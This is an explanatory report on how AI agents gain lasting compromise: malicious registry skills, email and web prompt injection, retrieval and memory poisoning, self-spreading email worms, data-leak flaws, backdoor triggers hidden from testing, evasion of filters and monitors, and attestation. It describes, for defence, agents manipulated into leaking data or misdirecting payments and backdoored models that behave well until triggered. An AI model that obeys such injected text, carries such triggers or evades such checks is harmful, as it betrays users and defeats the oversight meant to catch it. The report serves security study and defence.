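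Newer counts are higher and hard to compare. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills among about 150,000 in seven registries, including 262 in three registries that already had security checks. *SKILLLITE* (2026) quotes a Cisco figure that a campaign called ClawHavoc planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, or about 20% of all skills there at the time.

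Many of these malicious skills are copies. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 from ClawHub, but Yang, Ying and colleagues found that only 193 were different and confirmed 148. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 cases on ClawHub, counted copies separately and warned that its total would be out of date by publication because attackers often upload many skills at once. A user's risk therefore depends heavily on which registry they use and when, and none of these percentages applies to skills in general.

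### What the malicious skills do

Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the security problems in the skills' written instructions and only 8.5% in their program code. In many cases, though, the hostile text was just a way to get ordinary malware onto the computer. The most common technique was to download and run an outside program, and 86.3% of the skills in *MalSkillBench* asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. *MalSkillBench* describes most of its real-world sample as familiar software supply-chain abuse in a new setting.

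A smaller number of skills create a foothold in the agent itself. *MalSkillBench* includes some that redefine the agent's identity and goals, and others that attach to the start or end of its sessions. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes skills that plant other, hidden skills. An owner who deletes only the skill they installed would leave the hidden ones in place.

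Registries use automatic scanners to find malicious skills, but the scanners produce so many warnings that users may start to ignore them. On ClawHub, one scanner advised against installing 45.8% of the skills it checked. Yang, Ying and colleagues compared six scanners, and the one with the best overall score missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of harmless ones.

Malicious skills are rare in most collections, so even with those error rates, most of the skills this scanner blocks would be harmless. If 100 out of 100,000 skills were malicious, close to the rate after the recheck of Liu and colleagues' data, the scanner would catch 93 of them and also block about 6,300 harmless skills. Only about 1 in 69 blocked skills would be malicious. Scanners missed some attacks even after detecting the hostile behaviour, because they rated it as minor or dismissed it in a later review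 step.

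## Web pages, emails and indexed documents

An attacker who wants to use a plugin or startup file has to get something installed or edited. Web pages and emails are easier to use because agents routinely read them from strangers. Most hostile text of this kind can do harm only until the session ends, when the harness discards the context.

### How hostile text outlasts a session

Hostile text can affect later sessions if the agent rereads the text's source, searches an index that contains it, or copies it into its own persistent state.

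**Rereading** changes nothing in the agent. The office assistant, for example, visits the printing company's price page every day. Whoever controls the page can change it between visits, so a harmless page may later become hostile.

Indexing often happens automatically. Some email assistants add every incoming message to the collection they search, so a stranger can put a document into it by sending an email.

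**Copying** puts the text into memory, a startup file or a skill, where it no longer depends on the original. Injected text can also lead an agent to run code that installs ordinary malware, as it did in two demonstrations that Brodt and colleagues describe, ZombAIs and an attack on the coding agent Devin. The malware stayed on the computer without further use of the model, so deleting the original text would not have removed it.

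Even if copying is rare, the risk adds up for an agent that reads a lot. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, give the chance of at least one lasting hostile entry after *N* pieces of outside content as

$$
1-(1-p_w)^N
$$

where $p_w$ is the chance that any one piece leaves hostile text in a store from which the agent can later retrieve it. If that chance were 1 in 10,000 and the office assistant read 100 emails and pages a day, the total would reach about 92% after 250 working days. The formula assumes that the chances are independent and that nobody finds or deletes an entry.

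### Why a few documents can be enough

Giving a model passages from a searchable collection is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a stored text $T_i$ for a question *Q* as

$$
S(Q,T_i)=\mathrm{Sim}\bigl(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T_i)\bigr)
$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ produce the lists of numbers for the question and the text, and Sim measures how close they are. The software gives the model just the *k* texts with the highest scores, however large the collection is, so an attacker only has to outrank a few passages on one subject.

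A poisoned text therefore works only if the search returns it and the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues wrote a separate part of each text for each of these conditions. They added five such texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions. But the search returned only five texts at a time, so the poisoned texts could fill the whole context and leave the model no clean text to compare them with.

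In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted poisoned records that a search would return only when the request contained a trigger. They searched for trigger words that would move any request containing them into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, where the poisoned records were the nearest neighbours. They tested driving, question-answering and health-record agents, with less than 0.1% of each collection poisoned. The search returned poisoned records 82% of the time, and the whole attack worked 63% of the time. The abstract gives an average attack success rate of over 80%, which matches the retrieval figure. Ordinary performance fell by less than 1%. The attack works only if someone puts the trigger into the request, which an outsider who can only add documents may be unable to do.

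A later paper, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), allowed the attacker only one poisoned text per question. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested a version of this attack on four system designs, all running GPT-5-mini, with 921 questions answerable from Wikipedia passages. The crafted passage claimed that many sources were outdated and that the latest data supported the false answer. Korn also tried a plain passage that only stated the same false answer. The attack rates below cover questions that the system answered correctly without poison and for which the search returned the planted passage.

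| Design | Correct without poison | Plain false passage succeeds | Crafted passage succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| An agent that can search repeatedly | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Ten copies of the model that each read one passage and debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| A model that works through whole articles in parts | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

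Letting the agent search again nearly halved the success of the crafted passage, probably because the agent could look for passages that contradicted it. The last design did best, but it received about 2,600 passages per question instead of ten, and Korn could not tell whether its method or the extra evidence made the difference. The debating system often failed to answer even without an attack, possibly because of how it differed from the original design.

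These rates may be lower than those in an office, because Korn kept only questions for which a normal search returned correct evidence. A question about one supplier's bank details may have only one genuine document to answer it, or none, in which case further searching wouldn't expose the false one.

Developers can also filter out suspicious passages after the search, before they reach the model. Papers on these filters report near-perfect results, but *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) found that many of the tests contain an accidental clue to which passages were planted. The software released with *PoisonedRAG* starts every planted passage with the exact target question, which genuine documents rarely contain. Of 21 published evaluations, at least 8 used passages built this way, and 5 others used poison that stood out by its length or repetition.

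Kumar and Sahaym then deleted only the question from the original poisoned passages. The search still returned 93% of them, but the share that the RAGuard filter missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. A buyer comparing filters should therefore ask how the test poison was made and how many genuine documents the filter removed at the setting it would use in practice. Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report that second figure.

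A filter can also cause errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. The defences stopped some attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared without a defence. An overall attack success rate hides these new failures because it combines them with the attacks prevented.

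### Morris-II

A hostile email in an index can also spread. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrates this with a worm called Morris-II. The attacker sends one email, which the recipient's assistant adds to its index. When the user later asks for help with another message, the assistant's search may return that email. The model then copies the hostile email's instructions into the new draft, along with private details from other emails. If the user sends the draft, the next recipient's assistant indexes it too, without any further action by the attacker.

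The researchers tested this on an email assistant they had built on Gemini 1.5 Flash. They ran 3,000 drafting tasks using the mailboxes of 20 employees from the public archive of the energy company Enron. Each mailbox held 100 real emails and one hostile email. When the search returned 20 emails, about 20% of replies and expanded drafts contained both an exact copy of the instructions and at least one private detail. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote a new email from a subject line alone.

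A real mailbox would probably give a lower rate. Twenty emails were about a fifth of each test mailbox, but in a mailbox of many thousands the hostile email would compete with far more messages. The hostile email also opened with a paragraph about Enron, which made it resemble much of the company's mail. Once the search had returned it, though, the instructions and the leak both survived in more than 90% of trials up to the eleventh assistant in a chain. By the twentieth, this had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails the model received.

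The stolen details went to the user's ordinary correspondents, not to the attacker, because the email program rather than the model chose the recipient. The details were also visible in the draft, so a user who read it before sending could have stopped the spread.

Cohen and colleagues also built a detector, the Virtual Donkey, which measures how much of a draft repeats the emails the model has just read. It caught every hostile draft in the main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. It was less reliable on emails from a different archive, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked. Because it looks for copied text, it may miss a worm whose wording changes as it spreads, as AgentWorm's did in direct messages.

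### How private data gets out

Morris-II could not send stolen data back to its creator, but in 2025 two flaws in commercial products made it possible to send stolen data to an attacker. Matsuoka lists five conditions for such a leak: the agent can reach a secret, something triggers the hostile behaviour, the agent has authority to act, the data has a permitted way out, and the attacker can receive it. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak.

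EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, its search could bring that email into the same context as confidential files. Copilot's answer could then send private data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything, because the surrounding software loaded outside content automatically.

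ShadowLeak, which Radware disclosed that September, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a Gmail account. When a user asked the agent to go through the inbox, a hostile email could lead the agent to use its browsing tool to send personal details to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen it. Microsoft and OpenAI fixed the flaws before the disclosures.

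Both attacks needed only private data, untrusted text and an outgoing channel in one session, with no change to the model or its memory. The hostile email could stay in the mailbox until the user made a suitable request. Each fix closed one route, but any assistant that reads mail and opens web pages still combines all three conditions. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) reports a similar leak from Google's assistant, in which a hostile email made the assistant open a web address containing the subject of another email. The paper also describes how an attacker could use this to build a worm that, unlike Morris-II, sends the stolen data back to the attacker.

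### How often current models follow injected text

Newer models follow hostile instructions much less often. Anthropic tests its models on a benchmark it developed with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a computer. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. The results were published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The figures come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and, for Fable 5, from The Decoder.

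| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% on a single attempt. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on this benchmark.

The number of attempts matters because sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an older benchmark, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time, but at least one of 100 attempts worked 63% of the time. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance, that second figure would have been about 99%, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others.

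An agent's environment also affects how well it resists attacks. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 5, tested as a browser agent, had no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had few failures when attacked directly through chat but more when attacked through tools and outside content, the route that matters for an agent reading email.

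A low injection rate doesn't rule out every danger in a document. Korn's plain passage contained a false statement and no instruction, so a model could ignore every hidden command and still repeat the false answer. Li and colleagues also found that a model that resists an immediate command may still follow one planted for later.

### Attackers who adapt

Defences often look strong because researchers test them on old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could keep changing their text until it worked. Ten dealt mainly with prompt injection and two with users trying to get forbidden answers. Some attacks used a second model that proposed new wordings, received a score for each and improved the best ones. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. The originally reported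 attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

Two of the defences change the prompt, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign trains the model to resist injection, but training on known attacks gave little protection against new ones, and the success rate rose from 2% for standard attacks to 96% for adapted ones.

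The filters did little better. Adapted attacks got past three of them, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time. The fourth, PIGuard, did best, but attacks still got past it 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office rules, such as a policy that staff must delete a temporary file after moving a meeting. A filter that blocked all such sentences would also block a lot of legitimate email.

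Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from the hostile text. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about this method and 95% when they did, because they could then write text that makes the agent act differently during the second run.

These attackers had large computing budgets, and the automated attacks on filters received the filter's confidence score after each try. A stranger sending an email may lack these advantages. Human participants had less feedback than the automated attacks, but as a group they succeeded in every case on a selected set of tests, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

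The same weakness appeared a year later in filters for poisoned documents. Kumar and Sahaym attacked their own filter using knowledge of how it worked, and 97.7% of the poisoned documents got through. Some newer designs keep untrusted text away from decisions about tools, so they don't have to rely on detection. Models have also improved since 2025, but their benchmark scores are hard to compare with these results because Gray Swan's benchmark draws on a collection of 1,130 attacks, while Nasr and colleagues' attackers revised their text after each failure. The 2.0% rate for Opus 5 therefore probably understates how often a patient attacker could succeed.

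## Triggers, and why testing seldom finds them

An agent can pass thousands of tests and still contain a latent foothold. How much we can learn from a clean result depends on what the trigger could be and how likely the tests were to include it.

### Kinds of trigger

A trigger can be almost any condition that the model or the software around it can detect. Matsuoka lists seven classes of trigger. The table regroups them by what must be true before the foothold takes effect, and adds another trigger, a user's routine "yes".

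| Trigger | What must be true | Where the hidden rule can be |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | An exact string appears in the input | Weights, chat template, memory, startup file, plugin |
| Combination of ordinary words | Two or more words appear together | Weights, memory, startup file, plugin |
| Date | A chosen day has arrived | Weights, memory or startup file, if the model sees the date; plugin code |
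| Place, language or speaker | The user is in a certain city, writes in a certain language or is a certain person | Weights, memory or startup file, if the context shows it; plugin code |
| Available tool | The agent has a particular tool or permission | Weights, memory or startup file, if the model sees the tool's description; plugin code |
| Retrieved record | A search returns a particular entry | The entry itself; weights that respond to its text |
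| Routine "yes" | The user confirms something | An instruction already in the context, memory or a startup file |
| State built up over several turns | Several events have happened, sometimes in a set order | Weights, memory, plugin |

A model can respond to a trigger only through what is in its context, whether the rule that tells it how to respond is in the weights, a note or a startup file. A backdoor set for 2027 stays inactive if nothing in the context indicates the date. A plugin's code, however, can read the computer's clock and language settings directly, so it can respond to conditions that never appear in the model's context.

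An attacker can require several words at once to trigger a backdoor, as in Back-Reveal. According to *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, this sharply reduces accidental activations. By contrast, a model with a learned backdoor triggered by "yes" alone would misbehave so often that users would soon notice. "Yes" works as a trigger only when an earlier instruction has told the agent what to do when the word next appears.

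Some triggers depend on who the user is rather than what they ask. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to a city such as Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, a request in French or Arabic, or a formal writing style. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to a particular speaker. It also cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. A company could test such a model, find nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its own work.

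*Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one hostile email plants a memory in the agent that takes effect only when the user later discusses a sensitive subject, such as their finances. The agent therefore behaves normally until the conversation contains information worth stealing.

An outsider can trigger a poisoned record without controlling what the user types. In *MemPoison*, an attack by Hongtao Wang and colleagues (separate from the memory benchmark of the same name), the attacker puts the trigger on a web page or in an email that the user asks the agent to summarise. The trigger resembles a person's or organisation's name, because memory systems tend to keep names unchanged when they rewrite a note. The attack succeeded in up to 95% of trials.

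A trigger can also be spread over time. *You Are the Trigger* cites Tong and colleagues (2024), who split a trigger into smaller strings across a conversation, so a filter that checks one message at a time never checks the whole trigger. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates in stages.

### Trigger, foothold and permission

In the earlier example, where a planted note gives false bank details for invoices above 1,000 euros, the note is the foothold, an invoice above that amount is the trigger, and access to the payment system is the permission to act. Deleting the note makes these invoices harmless, but blocking one invoice leaves the note in place for the next. If the assistant loses access to payments, the note remains, but the assistant can only draft a wrong payment, which a person might still approve.

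The same trigger can therefore have very different effects on different agents. In an invented example from Matsuoka, a company runs copies of one agent on laptops, build servers and cloud systems. Their shared memory contains a rule to forward the triggering message and delete every reachable backup, and a routine-looking email activates it in every copy. Copies that can only write text delete nothing, but they may still pass the email to others that have the access to delete backups.

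A test that counts only harmful actions can't distinguish an agent with no foothold from one that had no opportunity to act. This is why GPT-5.4 looked safe in Leong's tests until the last request was to send an email. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* measures trigger recognition and harmful action separately. Its backdoored agents produce a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" when they recognise the trigger, then carry out the attacker's task. If clean-up training stops the harmful action but the phrase still appears, part of the backdoor remains. Researchers can use this method to compare clean-up techniques, but it doesn't help an owner find a backdoor, because a real attacker would leave the phrase out.

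### What a clean test run establishes

Suppose a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 requests, and a company tests the agent on 10,000 requests chosen at random from its ordinary work. The chance that every test looks clean is

$$
P(\text{all clean})=(1-pq)^n
$$

where *p* is the share of requests that contain the trigger, *q* is the chance that the agent misbehaves when it does, and *n* is the number of tests. If the hidden rule always works, *q* is 1 and the result is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90%. Once the agent handles a million requests a day, the trigger appears about ten times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, the company would need about 300,000 tests.

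If *n* random tests all pass, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 10,000 tests, this limit is 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300 failures a day if the company handles a million requests a day.

Even this limit holds only if the tests match real use in every way that affects the trigger, and if the testers would recognise a failure. A trigger set for a future date breaks the first condition. SilentCall's trigger was a date in 2026, so a million tests run in 2025 with the clock set correctly would not have revealed it.

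Testers can change the date that the agent sees, and covering every day of the next ten years takes only about 3,650 tests. Combinations are much harder to cover. Ten years of dates, 50 languages and 100 sets of tools give more than 18 million cases, even if the wording of the request stays the same. Even a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens has about 2.4 billion possible two-token phrases.

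One try per case may also be too few. GPT-5.6-sol leaked in only a quarter of Leong's runs that included a request to send, so a tester who tried the right trigger once would usually see no leak. Ten tries would lower the chance of missing it to about 6%.

The calculation also assumes that the trigger turns up by chance. An attacker can include a phrase in every email they send, even if it appears in only one of 100,000 ordinary requests, so the failure rate in ordinary use doesn't limit the failure rate under deliberate attack. Random testing is better suited to finding accidental faults.

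Matsuoka adds that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify it for use in a different harness. The trigger may depend on a tool, memory or document that was absent from the test.

### Effects that appear several steps later

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. In an article carried by Stuff, the colleague describes four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Attacks that used slow drift or a backdoor trigger could pass checks on individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. An evaluator who stopped testing soon after the agent read the hostile text could wrongly conclude that the attack had failed.

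Some attacks also looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they took effect. A monitor that becomes less strict when an agent's behaviour seems to improve could therefore miss them.

The study, published in *IEEE Access* according to the Russian technology site iXBT, supports testing the whole sequence, from the first write to memory through to later tool calls. The article in Stuff gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how much better such tests would perform. Simulated attacks also can't show how common the problem is in real use.

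Other work supports longer tests. In *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that adapt to the agent's replies, every type of attack succeeded more often against GPT-4o and Qwen-3 as the number of turns increased. One type reached a success rate of about 90% against Qwen-3 by the third turn. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) found that compromised agents could keep their normal task scores, and it recommends examining the steps agents take as well as their results.

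An agent's memory changes after testing, so an old result may no longer apply. *remembering more*, a paper on how accumulated memory affects safety, tests for this by saving copies of the memory at different times and running the same requests with each copy. It also runs the requests with an empty memory, to separate failures that memory causes from those the model would produce anyway. The paper studies how ordinary memories build up, rather than attacks. The method would catch a planted rule only if the test requests included its trigger.

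A monitor can detect an attack without knowing its trigger if the attack requires a recognisable series of tool calls. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, found that attacks on one kind of agent succeeded only if the agent called the memory tool before the email tool. A monitor can see this sequence only if the agent reads memory through a visible tool call. An agent that loads all its memories at the start of a session makes no such call.

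### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover an unknown trigger from a model. It has the model generate text without a user's request. Because models memorise some of their training data, this text may contain pieces of the examples that planted the backdoor. According to Khilar, the scanner generates text with 510 different settings and looks for phrases that draw an unusual share of the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one.

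The scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. This is a large improvement on the Trojan Detection Challenge, where one common search method recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as random sentences did. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, which could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. The test also used backdoors planted by researchers, so the 88% detection rate may not apply to backdoors that an attacker designs to evade the scanner.

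The scanner depends on the trigger appearing in memorised text, which is less likely when the trigger is a subject or a tone instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that activates when a user sounds obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about a book title that would not have activated it. The test covered only the text-generation step, in one setting, so it doesn't give a detection rate for the full scanner, but it does show that this step can reveal little about this kind of trigger.

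This kind of scanner needs access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of an online service usually don't have. It also examines only the model, so an agent with clean weights and a poisoned memory would pass.

Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of neural network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can build a backdoor that no efficient examination of the weights can detect. Khilar also cites Kaneko's argument that backdoors installed by training on poisoned examples can be reconstructed, because an auditor can recover any rule that a model can learn from examples. The proofs rule out a scanner that finds every possible backdoor, but some searches could still succeed.

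### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that checks a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, for signs that the model is about to misbehave. In 2024, Anthropic tested a probe on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers built it from simple pairs of answers, such as "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, and used no examples of the trigger. The probe's scores separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

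Probes can be used without knowing the trigger in advance, which is a major advantage. But a probe detects a backdoor only when the trigger is present, so adding a probe to a test doesn't help in the 90% of test runs in the earlier example that never include the trigger. Probes are more useful for monitoring an agent at work, where they can check every request.

At that scale, even a low false-alarm rate causes problems. Khilar cites a related method, Watch the Weights, that flags 56% to 100% of backdoor prompts with false alarms on at most 1% of harmless ones. If a system received a million requests a day, ten of them real triggers, the method would catch six to ten attacks and, at a 1% rate, raise about 10,000 false alarms. It can also detect only behaviour that appears in its calibration data.

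Later work shows that recognising a trigger and stopping its effect are different problems. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Disabling other features suppressed it. A defender who disables a feature that responds to the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

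A probe trained to recognise harmful requests could miss those that contain a trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless request. Poisoned memory may be even harder to detect, because a model that accepts a false account number as true may show no internal sign of misbehaviour when it prepares the payment.

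### When others learn the trigger

People other than the attacker may be able to discover a secret trigger and use it. Anyone who can read a poisoned note, a chat template or a plugin's instructions can usually read the trigger condition too. Only a backdoor in the weights hides its trigger well, and even then other attackers can use the same methods that help defenders reconstruct it.

A backdoor may not need the exact trigger phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* replaced the original trigger words with different ones and still got harmful responses. Moving the trigger to another place in the prompt also made little difference. Khilar likewise expects that training a model on one trigger may make close variants work. This gives testers more chances to find a backdoor by accident, but a filter for the original phrase may not block the attack.

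Once someone publishes the trigger for a widely used model, anyone can send it to every agent still running that model, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. Matsuoka therefore treats secrecy as temporary. Keeping a discovered trigger private may give owners time to replace the model or remove the agent's access to sensitive tools, but it doesn't protect those who do neither.

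## What attestation can and cannot prove

Attestation is checkable evidence that a system is running exactly the components it is supposed to run. With it, an owner can detect that a file has changed without knowing the trigger hidden in it. If an office approves its assistant on Monday, attestation can show that the same assistant is running on Friday, but not that it was safe on Monday.

### Hashes, signatures, provenance and attestation

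People often use these words interchangeably, although they refer to different kinds of evidence.

A hash is a short number that software computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Matching hashes therefore show that two files are identical, but they don't show who made the files.

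The holder of a secret key signs a file by using the key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If it is valid, either the holder or someone who stole the key signed exactly this file.

A provenance record describes where something came from, what produced it and what it was made from. Anyone could have written the record unless it is signed, and even then it is only as reliable as the signer.

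In remote attestation, a running computer's hardware signs a report of which software the computer has loaded, so that someone elsewhere can check the machine before sending it anything secret.

### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose the office assistant runs on a rented cloud machine, and the office wants to know what software the machine is running before giving it the mailbox password. The machine needs a trusted execution environment, an area whose memory the hardware encrypts with keys that the cloud company's software never holds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes one that covers both an ordinary processor and Nvidia's AI chips (GPUs).

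The first step is measurement. In a common method, the machine hashes each component before running it and adds the result to a running total:

$$
R_i = H\bigl(R_{i-1}\,\|\,H(c_i)\bigr)
$$

Here $c_i$ is the component, *H* is the hash function, and the bars mean that the two values are joined. The final total depends on every component and on their order, so a program that loads late can't erase the trace of one that loaded earlier.

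The hardware then signs the measurement with a key that never leaves the chip. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, the GPU derives this key by mixing a secret built into the chip with measurements of its own firmware. A chain of five certificates connects the key to Nvidia. The office also sends a fresh random number for the hardware to include in its report, so that no one can pass off an old report as new.

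Finally, the office's checking program verifies the certificates and the signature, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. It needs one report for the processor's side and another for the GPU. If every check passes, it releases the password.

The result is only as reliable as the approved list. If someone has put a harmful program on the list, the hardware will measure that program correctly and the check will succeed.

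### What an agent's manifest must cover

Hardware normally measures the software that starts the machine. These measurements may leave out most of the agent's parts that an attacker would alter, such as a startup file that the harness reads later. The owner therefore needs a manifest, a signed list of every approved part and its hash. A small program measured by the hardware can check the parts against this list before the agent loads them.

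Matsuoka compared the parts of an agent and showed that any lasting part can carry a hidden rule, so the manifest needs at least the following entries.

| Part | What to record | A change it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of every file in the version actually used | A substituted, edited or newly quantised model |
| Adapters | Hash of each one, and how the harness applies it | An added adapter with a backdoor |
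| Tokenizer | Hash of the files that convert text to tokens | A mapping that gives the model different words from those the user typed |
| Chat template | Hash of the template | An inserted instruction |
| Harness | Hash of the program and its libraries | An altered program |
| Startup files and settings | Hash of each file, including hooks | A new standing instruction or automatic command |
| Plugins and skills | Version and hash of the whole package | An unreviewed update |
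| Tool descriptions | Hash of the full text the model receives, and the server's address | A reworded description |
| Policy | Permissions, approval rules and sandbox settings | A permission switched to "always allow" |
| Approved memory snapshot | Hash and date of a reviewed copy | Any difference from that copy, harmful or not |

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that save a model's internal calculations and reuse them. In one experiment it cites, the model could reach a different decision when it used this saved state than when it recalculated from the same visible text. An auditor who reads only the text could miss the cause, so for these agents the manifest should also record which inputs and which model produced the saved state.

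Customers of an online model can't fill in the first row because they never receive the weights. Unless the provider offers attestation of its own machines, they can only record the provider's version name and trust the provider to serve that version.

### A changed settings file and a poisoned note

On Monday, the office manager approves a manifest for her assistant. On Wednesday, a package's install script adds a hook to the assistant's settings file, as Mini Shai-Hulud did on developers' computers. When the assistant restarts on Thursday, the checking program finds that the file's hash doesn't match the manifest and withholds the mailbox password. This check works without identifying the hook as malicious or determining when it would run.

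Also on Wednesday, the assistant read an email claiming that the printing company had changed banks, and it saved the new account number. It saved two true notes the same day, one about the manager's holiday and one about a customer who prefers phone calls. The hash of the memory store has changed too, but it changes every working day. If the checking program required Monday's hash, the assistant could never start with anything it had learned since.

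The manager therefore leaves live memory out of the check. She repairs the settings file and every remaining hash matches, but the assistant still pays the false account. Comparing the memory with Monday's snapshot would have shown her three new notes, but not which one was false.

### What a successful check leaves open

Attestation can't detect that a part was already harmful when the owner approved it. A SilentCall model's weights have the same hash before and after the trigger date, so a backdoored model that the owner had approved would keep passing attestation. Valid signatures have the same weakness. The malicious TanStack packages had correct certificates of origin, and Amazon's own release process published the altered version of its Q assistant.

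Remote tools can change without the owner seeing it. The publisher of the office's currency converter could alter the program on the server to keep a copy of every request but leave the tool's description untouched, so the description's hash would still match. The office could ask the publisher to attest the server's software, but someone would then have to review each new version. Even a tool that works as intended can return hostile text. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) treats tool output as only partly trusted, because a signature can show which tool returned a text, but an attacker may have written what the tool read.

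A check also describes the agent only at the moment it runs. If the agent edits its own startup file an hour later, the result is out of date, and the owner learns of the change only at the next check. Repeating the check before important actions shortens this gap. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) closes it for individual payments with a single-use user approval that names the tool, the recipient and the amount. If the recipient changes after the user approves, the approval is no longer valid.

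### Signing, inventories and trusted hardware in practice

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025, and Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Software inventories, also called bills of materials, list the components inside a product. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both describe AI models and data sets. After a case like TanStack, an inventory lets a company quickly find which of its agents contain the bad package, but it doesn't detect the attack itself. The fact that these formats exist doesn't show how many publishers fill them in.

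Confidential computing, the use of trusted execution environments for cloud work, is more developed for ordinary processors than for AI chips. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found that only two cloud companies, Microsoft and Google, offered Nvidia's H100 chips in this mode for production use. The H100 does not encrypt its main memory or the links between GPUs, but the newer Blackwell chips protect both.

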